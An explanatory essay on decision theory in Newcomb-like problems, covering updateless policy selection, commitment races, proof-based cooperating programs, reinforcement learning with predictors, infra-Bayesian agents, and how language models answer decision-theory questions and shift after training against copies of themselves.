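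If the predictor fills the opaque box only when it can prove that the agent will take one box, the problem rewards agents for reasoning in a way that a weaker observer can follow. Suppose that one agent consists of a single instruction to take one box, and that another reaches the same decision after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. The first agent gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing, although both take one box.

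That doesn't excuse the agent in Drescher's story, though, because the predictor correctly predicted that it would take both boxes. Almost any imperfect predictor will also predict some people more accurately than others, so a strict ban on such differences would exclude most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem.

Another reader objects that the extra axiom in the proof version gives the predictor an unfair advantage, because if the agent had a matching axiom about the predictor's consistency, both systems would be inconsistent. The reader adds that without the extra axiom, the predictor would find no proof of what the agent will do. This is a reasonable objection to Slepnev's model, but Drescher's original story doesn't mention axioms. Slepnev also didn't specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof. Even if we stipulate that it then leaves the opaque box empty, a UDT agent would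 still take both boxes.

A third reader thinks the problem contradicts itself, because it treats the forecast as depending on the agent's choice when we work out what the predictor does, but not when the agent decides. A two-boxer would see this as the usual difference between what a choice indicates and what it causes. The predictor's reliability is harder to explain, because an agent with far more computing power than the predictor could calculate the forecast and then do the opposite. Such an agent needs some reason to expect the forecast to be right, such as the predictor's record with similar agents.

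### Choosing a policy early

In 2017 Demski proposed a remedy that turns the results of later thinking into observations. Suppose the agent can run its logical inductor for n steps before it has to act. It stops first at a much earlier step, f(n), which might be the logarithm of n, and uses its beliefs at that point to choose a policy. Each policy is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs, Pₙ, as its input and returns an act:

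best policy = the p that maximises E[U | the agent adopts p], by the beliefs at step f(n)

act = best policy(Pₙ)

The agent also chooses a policy pseudo-randomly now and then, so that it learns what the others are worth.

The predictor in Demski's version runs for g(n) steps, where g(n) is less than n. Suppose n is 1,000,000, g(n) is 1,000, and the agent chooses its policy at step 20. It can't yet calculate the forecast. If its early beliefs are reasonable, it expects the predictor to repeat those 20 steps, see which policy the agent chose, and decide accordingly whether to fill the box. Always taking one box then looks worth $1,000,000, and always taking both looks worth $1,000. The agent therefore chooses always taking one box, and the predictor works this out and fills the box. By step 1,000,000 the agent knows that the box is full, but it still follows its policy and leaves the $1,000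 behind. If it had waited until step 5,000 to choose a policy, it would already have known the forecast and taken both boxes.

The best policy depends on how the predictor's confidence determines the amount in the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box, the agent can do so with a probability just above 95% and earn nearly $50 more on average than by always taking one box. If the amount is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the best policy is to always take one box.

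Demski applies the method to several other problems. In evidential blackmail, the agent refuses to pay because no policy changes the probability of a scandal. In a new case, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it plants the flowers. But its axioms or first sensory data may already imply that it exists, and then no choice of f makes it choose its policy early enough. The remedy therefore depends on what the agent knows at the start as well as on how long it thinks.

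### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a remote digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd.

An agent that can't calculate the digit within f(n) steps should give odd and even a probability of about 50% each. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950, just as it is with a fair coin, so the agent adopts it. Later it calculates that the digit is odd, and it pays. This is even harder to accept than paying after an unlucky coin toss, because the agent knows that the reward was mathematically impossible.

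If the agent can calculate the digit before it chooses a policy, it refuses. With a slower-growing f, the agent pays in more cases, but for any fixed digit it eventually refuses as n increases. If finding the digit takes s steps and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent pays until n reaches about 2ˢ.

Some kinds of uncertainty don't help. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers a reasoner that is unsure which theory it is in. The digits of pi follow a simple pattern, so a powerful reasoner of this kind already predicts them well, even if it doesn't know that it is dealing with arithmetic. It assigns very little probability to a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it. It therefore can't give the world where the digit is even the serious weight that a policy of paying requires.

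Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent could look for such problems at the start and commit itself as soon as it found one. Demski replied that a logical inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise the problems or decide what to do about them.

### How early is early enough?

Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because nothing in it determines f. An agent that chooses too late already knows the facts it would have done better to ignore, while one that chooses too early commits to a policy based on beliefs that may be nonsense, since logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs after a short time. His results describe only the agent's long-run behavior, which takes longer to reach when f grows more slowly.

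Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage, in which an even earlier set of beliefs decides how to use the early ones. Demski would rather consult human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. He worries that an agent may give up control to beings we don't think exist if it ignores too much, and may miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the problem, objects to Ngo's suggestion because each extra stage, while protecting the agent from more unwelcome facts, gives more power to a very ignorant version of itself. Soto thinks no general solution is possible, because knowing in advance which information to use would require either having thought about it already or starting with a lucky set of beliefs.

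The troll bridge remains unsolved however slowly f grows, because the early beliefs will, Demski argues, eventually reflect the proof that crossing is bad.

A related proposal, UDT 2, lets the agent decide how long to think before it chooses a policy. Like Demski's method, and unlike UDT 1.1, it represents policies as programs instead of tables that match inputs to outputs. When Paul Christiano asked how policy selection differed from UDT 2, Demski answered that he could define his own method precisely, and that it was "mostly updateless" to a degree set by f. He didn't expect it to solve any problem that UDT 2 would get wrong. The two methods are also more alike than they seem, because an agent using policy selection can choose the policy of thinking longer before settling on anything else.

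Both proposals still require good early beliefs. An agent that decides how long to think must at least know how unreliable its first impressions are. Ideally, its early beliefs would allow for everything later thinking might reveal, so the policy it chose would respond sensibly to each possibility. Demski knew of no way to construct such beliefs.

### Players who profit from being predictable

Choosing early is more dangerous when the other party also has something to gain. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate her perfectly. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human doesn't know in detail how UDT works, but she has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor.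 She writes 9, confident that the agent will predict this and write 1, which it does.

Soares and Fallenstein find it troubling that the better predictor does worse. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to one in which a human and an agent each write a number from 0 to 3, with a maximum total of 3. Writing 1 earns the human $1 if the agent writes 1 or 2. Writing 2 earns her $2 if the agent foresees it and writes 1. If the agent writes 2 whenever it fails to foresee her choice, she does better on average by writing 2 than by writing 1 as long as the agent foresees it more than half the time, so the result doesn't depend on perfect prediction.

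Readers of that post compare the game to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One reader points out that the human gets the same result as someone who shows her number and leaves the room before the other player chooses. Because the agent can foresee her move, she can commit to it without saying anything.

Whether the agent should have done anything differently depends on whether its policy affects her choice. If she would write 9 whatever the agent's policy, it can get at most $1. But suppose her choice does depend on its policy, and it accepts $1 only with probability q. Writing 9 then earns her 9q dollars on average, while writing 5 earns her $5 if the agent answers with 5. She should write 5 if q is below 5/9. An agent that sometimes refuses may therefore do better against players who think ahead, but it loses money on average against those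 who don't.

### The race to commit

Demski later argued that this problem becomes much worse when both players are updateless. An updateless agent tries to fix its policy before it learns the other player's, so that the other has to respond to it. It also wants to know how the other would respond to each policy, so that it can choose the one that works out best for it. This works well against an opponent that simply chooses its best response. The updateless driver commits to going straight, and the other driver swerves.

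Two updateless drivers each want to commit first. Suppose going straight is worth 3 if the other driver swerves and −10 if they crash, and swerving is always worth 0. Before studying the other closely, each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will give way to a firm commitment. Committing is then worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4, so both commit and crash. Closer study might have prevented the crash, but each fears that waiting to find out what the other will do would let the other force them to swerve.

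The race to commit first also makes the decision harder. The agent must choose a policy for every way its opponent might behave, which is more complicated than choosing a single act, and it must do so quickly and simply. An updateless agent can coordinate with itself across different observations because it uses the same prior beliefs throughout, but two separate agents may start from different priors. If each refuses to learn about the other, they are unlikely to discover the difference.

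Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* presents this as a general trade-off. An agent that lets its act depend on a piece of information can respond well to the facts, but other agents may exploit the way it responds. Ignoring the information prevents this exploitation, but the agent may then do something foolish. Learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore doesn't help, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned.

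In the discussion of Soto's post, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent should never have to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated in describing such agents as scared of learning. But he argued that the past self has to decide in advance which information should affect which acts, and that agents with different priors will decide this differently. Yudkowsky's account explains how an agent can stay consistent over time, but not how two such agents would agree on which of them gives way.

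Another commenter proposed that agents take account of everything they calculate but choose policies as if they had not yet observed anything. Such an agent never has a reason to stop thinking, so the race to commit has a natural end. However, it refuses to pay when the coin is a digit of pi, which the commenter accepts because such muggings seem unlikely to be common. It would presumably also take both boxes in Drescher's problem, because there too the troublesome knowledge comes from a calculation. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, and that agents who draw the line elsewhere may still try to exploit agents of this kind.

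Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. A more capable agent finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents may find better ways both to cooperate and to get an unfair share. Which of these abilities grows faster is an open question, so there is reason to doubt that coordination will come automatically, but this doesn't show that it will fail.

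More recent work on trust between an agent and its future selves doesn't settle when the agent should stop thinking. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned online paper, the 2025 theorem of Demski and colleagues implies that a UDT 1.0 agent has no strict preference for rewriting itself if it is logically omniscient and has a coherent prior. An omniscient agent has no later calculations whose results could tempt it, so the theorem leaves out the main difficulty in Drescher's problem. The unsigned paper tries to replace omniscience with a weaker condition on how the agent learns, under which any gain from rewriting itself vanishes on average in the long run.

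### Bounded programs that read each other's code

Two programs can sometimes cooperate by reasoning about each other, even if one has far more computing power. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considers a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the copy dilemma, in which each program can read the other's source code.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate with each other, and neither side could gain by switching to a different program. But adding a comment to one copy, or translating it into another programming language, makes both defect. Critch wanted cooperation that didn't depend on such details.

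Critch's main example is FairBot, which searches for a proof of up to about k characters that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other to cooperate first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

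In fact, two FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that a FairBot with limit k cooperates with another just like it, and write □ₖ for "provable in at most k characters". If there were a proof of p(k) within the limit, both programs would find it and cooperate, so p(k) would be true. This much follows from their code, for every k:

□ₖ p(k) → p(k)

Ordinary Löb's theorem doesn't apply here because it requires that p(k) be true if it has a proof of any length, and the programs' code ensures this only for proofs of at most k characters. Critch proves a version for proofs of limited length. If a system proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, and f grows fast enough, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For a practical proof system, he estimates that f needs to grow only somewhat faster than the logarithm of k. FairBot's limit grows much faster, in proportion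 to k.

FairBot is also safe from exploitation, because a sound proof system contains no proof that a defecting opponent will cooperate. Critch extends the result to any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation within a search limit that allows for the length of the other's code. The programs may be written quite differently and have very unequal search limits, as long as both limits exceed the threshold.

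Critch regards this as a challenge to CDT. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer affects the other, so CDT seems to favour printing "defect". Critch replies that no program can defect against a FairBot while the FairBot cooperates. A causal theorist can accept this as a good reason to install FairBot before the opponent reads the code, but deny that it shows anything about which answer is best afterwards.

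FairBot avoids the trap in Drescher's problem because it never compares the payoffs of its acts given what its opponent will do. A program that did compare them would defect as soon as it had proved that its opponent would cooperate. A FairBot opponent would therefore find no proof that the program would cooperate, and would defect too. But FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Critch's theorem doesn't establish how large the threshold is in practice, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so a program that checked them one by one might need an impractical amount of time.

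## What do learning agents do in Newcomb-like problems?

Critch's programs cooperate because their designers gave them a rule for reasoning about other programs. Many artificial agents have no such rule and rely on *reinforcement learning*, in which they try different acts and gradually come to favour those that brought the most reward. Such an agent can learn without deciding whether to treat its acts as causes or as evidence. If someone is predicting its behaviour, experience will still lead it to favour taking one box or two, depending on what exactly the predictor foresees.

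### Predicting the act or the probabilities

Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times and keeps an estimate of the average payoff of each act. It usually takes the act with the higher estimate but sometimes tries the other. If the predictor foresees each act with 90% accuracy, including the experimental ones, one-boxing pays $900,000 on average and two-boxing pays $101,000. The agent therefore learns to take one box, as do the boundedly rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues.

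Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor knows p but can't foresee the outcome of each random choice. As in Aaronson's proposal, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then pays p × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both | Average over all rounds |
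|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |

An agent that keeps its estimates up to date finds at every stage that two-boxing pays better, so it keeps lowering p, its probability of one-boxing. Its winnings fall towards $1,000 a round. Each comparison is correct, but they all omit the fact that regular one-boxing leads to the box being filled.

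This is a weaker objection to CDT than it may seem, because an agent that followed CDT and could set p before the predictor read it would set p to 1. The learner does badly because it assigns values only to individual acts, not to the probabilities with which it chooses them.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, concentrate on the second kind of predictor. They consider it more realistic for artificial agents, because a program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code may know the probabilities it uses. In their everyday example, a self-driving car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days. Other drivers treat it the same way every day, so caution looks worthwhile. But once they know the car is always cautious, they cut in front of it more often, which makes its journeys longer and removes some of the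 safety benefit.

### Where learning can settle

The usual model for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of acts, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state based on the current state and act, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In a *Newcomb-like decision process*, as Bell and colleagues define it, the next state and the reward may also depend directly on the agent's policy, π, which gives the probability of each act in each state. The reward for taking act a in state s and arriving in state s′ is therefore R(s, a, s′, π), instead of R(s, a, s′) as in an ordinary process.

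The learning agents considered here estimate the future reward from each act and use those estimates to choose. An *ε-greedy* agent picks an act at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the act with the highest estimate. A *softmax* agent gives every act some probability, with more for acts with higher estimates, and favours those acts more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls.

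Their main theorem is that such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that, given the policy, every act the agent takes is at least as good as any alternative. The theorem assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and that in the long run it takes only the acts with the highest estimates. The proof idea is that if some other act were better under the policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the agent would move away from the policy. In Newcomb's problem with the second kind of predictor, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes, so the agent cannot settle on the best policy, which is always taking one box.

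The agent's estimates are accurate only if it keeps trying every act. If it stops, the theorem guarantees only that the acts it still takes are equally good. Any policy of always taking the same act meets that condition, so an agent could settle on one-boxing because it never found out that two-boxing pays more.

The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent that keeps experimenting will usually take both boxes. Suppose an ε-greedy agent averages all its past rewards from each act and experiments very rarely. While it usually one-boxes, the opaque box is almost always full, and its experiments with two-boxing pay $1,001,000, so two-boxing eventually becomes its usual act. The predictor then leaves the box empty, and the next round pays $1,000. This is $999,000 short of a million, enough to cancel the extra $1,000 from 999 experiments, so the agent goes back to one-boxing. Its policy never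 settles, but it takes one box in nearly every round. The conditions that Bell and colleagues derive for long-run frequencies allow this. They also allow almost constant two-boxing, which could happen if an agent started with two-boxing and tried one-boxing only when the box was empty.

Some problems have several ratifiable policies, and a learning agent may not find the best one. In one example, the agent plays against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy. Both receive 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because choosing A yields nothing against an opponent that always chooses B. An agent that learns to always choose B receives half of what it would get by always choosing A.

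Bell and colleagues prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists whenever transitions and rewards change continuously with the policy, but an agent may never reach it. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death knows how likely the traveller is to go to each city but can't foresee how a coin will land, so tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An ε-greedy agent always favours one act, so it can't settle on choosing each city half the time. Softmax agents do better. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, and escaping him is worth 10, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and simulated softmax agents reliably learned this if the temperature fell slowly enough.

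Cooling a softmax agent slowly doesn't always make it settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three acts, where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. They prove that the agent almost surely never settles in this problem, because rewards push it further away from that policy when it gets close.

Even the share of rounds in which an agent takes each act may keep changing. Bell and colleagues give the example of a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. After many rounds of rock, paper looks best, and after many rounds of paper, scissors does. An agent that always played rock would draw every round and score 0, while the ratifiable policy, which mixes the three equally, averages −3. In five simulated runs of an ε-greedy agent,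 the share of rounds in which it played rock swung up and down, and the swings grew longer. Bell and colleagues believe that the shares never settle, but they have not proved it.

A learner can avoid this by assigning values to whole policies. It would try "always take one box" for a while, note that it wins about $1,000,000 a round, and compare this with its winnings under other policies. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite shows that such learners usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. This is harder in practice because there are far more policies than acts, and methods for learning the values of acts are much better developed.

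### Updating on an act or on a plan

An agent that already has a model of its environment can plan instead of learning by trial and error, but it must also decide whether to evaluate acts or policies. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers an agent that alternates between acting and observing. A hidden state of the environment can influence both its actions and its observations.

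One of their examples is the toxoplasmosis problem, a version of the smoking lesion. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also has unpleasant side effects. Someone hands the agent a kitten, which she would enjoy petting. As with smoking, she should refrain according to EDT without the tickle defence, but go ahead according to CDT.

Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to apply EDT to a series of decisions. The agent can update on her next act alone or on her entire policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the population has the parasite. Infected people pet any given kitten 80% of the time and uninfected people 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. The agent will be offered one kitten today and another tomorrow, and any side effects will appear tonight.

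| What she updates on | Probability of side effects tonight |
|---|---|
| Petting today's kitten | 80% |
| A plan to pet both | 94% |
| A plan to pet only today's | 50% |

The second figure is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04). In the third row, petting one kitten and refusing the other cancel out as evidence. An evidential theorist therefore has to say whether an act the agent has only planned is already evidence about tonight.

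CDT has only one natural extension, because it doesn't matter whether the agent intervenes on one act or on all of them. Intervening on tomorrow's act gives no information about tonight, so the probability of side effects is 50% under every plan.

Everitt and colleagues set learning aside and assume that the agent's model is accurate in the relevant ways. They show that "follow EDT" is an incomplete instruction for an agent that makes more than one decision, but they don't explain how the agent could discover the correlations that EDT needs.

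### Planning for the worst case

A predictor makes it hard to learn a model of the environment. A standard Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses, and its usual guarantees require the true environment to be among them. If the environment contains other agents that model the learner, the true environment may be too complicated for the learner to represent as a hypothesis.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators introduced in 2020, relaxes this requirement. A hypothesis can be a whole set of possible environments, with no probabilities assigned among them. The agent works out the expected reward of a policy in each environment, takes the lowest figure as the policy's value, and chooses the policy with the highest value:

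value of π = the minimum, over environments e in the set, of E[reward | π, e]

The agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. Each member of their set evaluates a reward function f by the formula

λ × E[f] + b

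where λ is a weight and b is a constant. When an observation rules out some possible histories, a Bayesian learner forgets them. The infra-Bayesian update adds the reward the agent would have expected in those histories to b. This is meant to keep the agent's later evaluations consistent with those it made before the observation, which is also the aim of choosing a policy in advance.

To represent a predictor, the set of environments itself can depend on the agent's policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor with accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). The agent's expected reward is therefore

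11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p

The expected reward rises with p, the probability of taking one box, if the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls if α is below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, and earned the highest reward available.

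Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and the experiment tests only planning. Planning for the worst case also adds nothing when both are known. Any agent that used the same model and chose the policy with the best expected reward would have done equally well. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they did not run a CDT or EDT agent for comparison. They acknowledge that EDT also recommends one box here, and 0.55 is exactly EDT's threshold for these prizes. They object that EDT reaches the answer for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems, which this experiment doesn't examine.

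They did run Bayesian agents as baselines in other tests, which had no predictor. In one, the agent repeatedly chose between two options that paid 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying option also carried a chance of losing 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knew the true world:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
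|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

Planning for the worst case protected the agent against a badly mistaken prior but lowered its performance when the world was usually safe. These experiments have not yet shown that an infra-Bayesian agent can *learn* to deal with a predictor whose accuracy or method it doesn't know.

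### What language models answer

Language models first learn from large amounts of text, some of it about Newcomb's problem, so they can discuss such cases without having faced a predictor. Oesterheld and other researchers created a set of multiple-choice questions, now called DTBench, to test how well models reason about these problems and which theory they favour. DTBench contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, according to Epoch AI.

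*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports how AI models answer questions about situations where someone accurately predicts a model's behaviour or where the model interacts with near copies of itself. On the questions with correct answers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, while guessing would score 40%. The best models have almost reached the maximum score, so these questions now reveal little about the differences between them.

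A model can answer such questions correctly whichever theory it favours. The attitude questions are meant to reveal which one it favours, but they are harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. But EDT and FDT almost always agree on these questions, as one of the dataset's creators points out in the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that evaluation, so the trend could equally be towards FDT. The review reports that Opus 4.7, when asked directly, says it does not endorse EDT.

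In the same discussion, Cooper went through 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so most of the disagreements don't suggest that the model follows FDT either. One of the 13 resembles a smoking lesion problem. Given the tickle defence, both theories would permit smoking, but the model chose the equivalent of abstaining. Cooper set aside a further group of questions that measure more than one thing. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to act more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. This counts as a CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT might also think no warning is necessary.

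Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all eight of the models from 2025 and 2026 defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six of the eight went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, and never cooperated at higher levels.

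In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff. At high similarity, they often also cited the idea that similar reasoners will choose alike. This reasoning fits EDT or FDT better than it fits concern for the other player. But three of the models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable, so some of the effect may come from how the question is framed. Each figure is based on only ten trials.

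### Training against copies

Reinforcement learning can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 2 and the other lost 1.

The model produced 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. If eight answers cooperate, each averages about −0.07 and each defecting answer averages about 1.07, so training makes defection more common. The other player shares the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of its random choice, as with Bell and colleagues' second kind of predictor.

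After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The model called cooperating with a copy irrational in none of 20 trials before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preferred theory in all 100 trials.

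The researchers designed the training to make the effect easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on such direct copies of the prisoner's dilemma. They don't know how large the effect would be in more realistic training. A reader who generally prefers FDT thought FDT, too, should probably recommend defecting here. The grading gives that view some support, because it compares each answer with its group's average. The reinforcement within a group therefore always adds up to zero, and 16 cooperating answers earn no more in total than 16 defecting ones. The copies could gain points by cooperating in the game described to them, but the training did not reward them for doing so.
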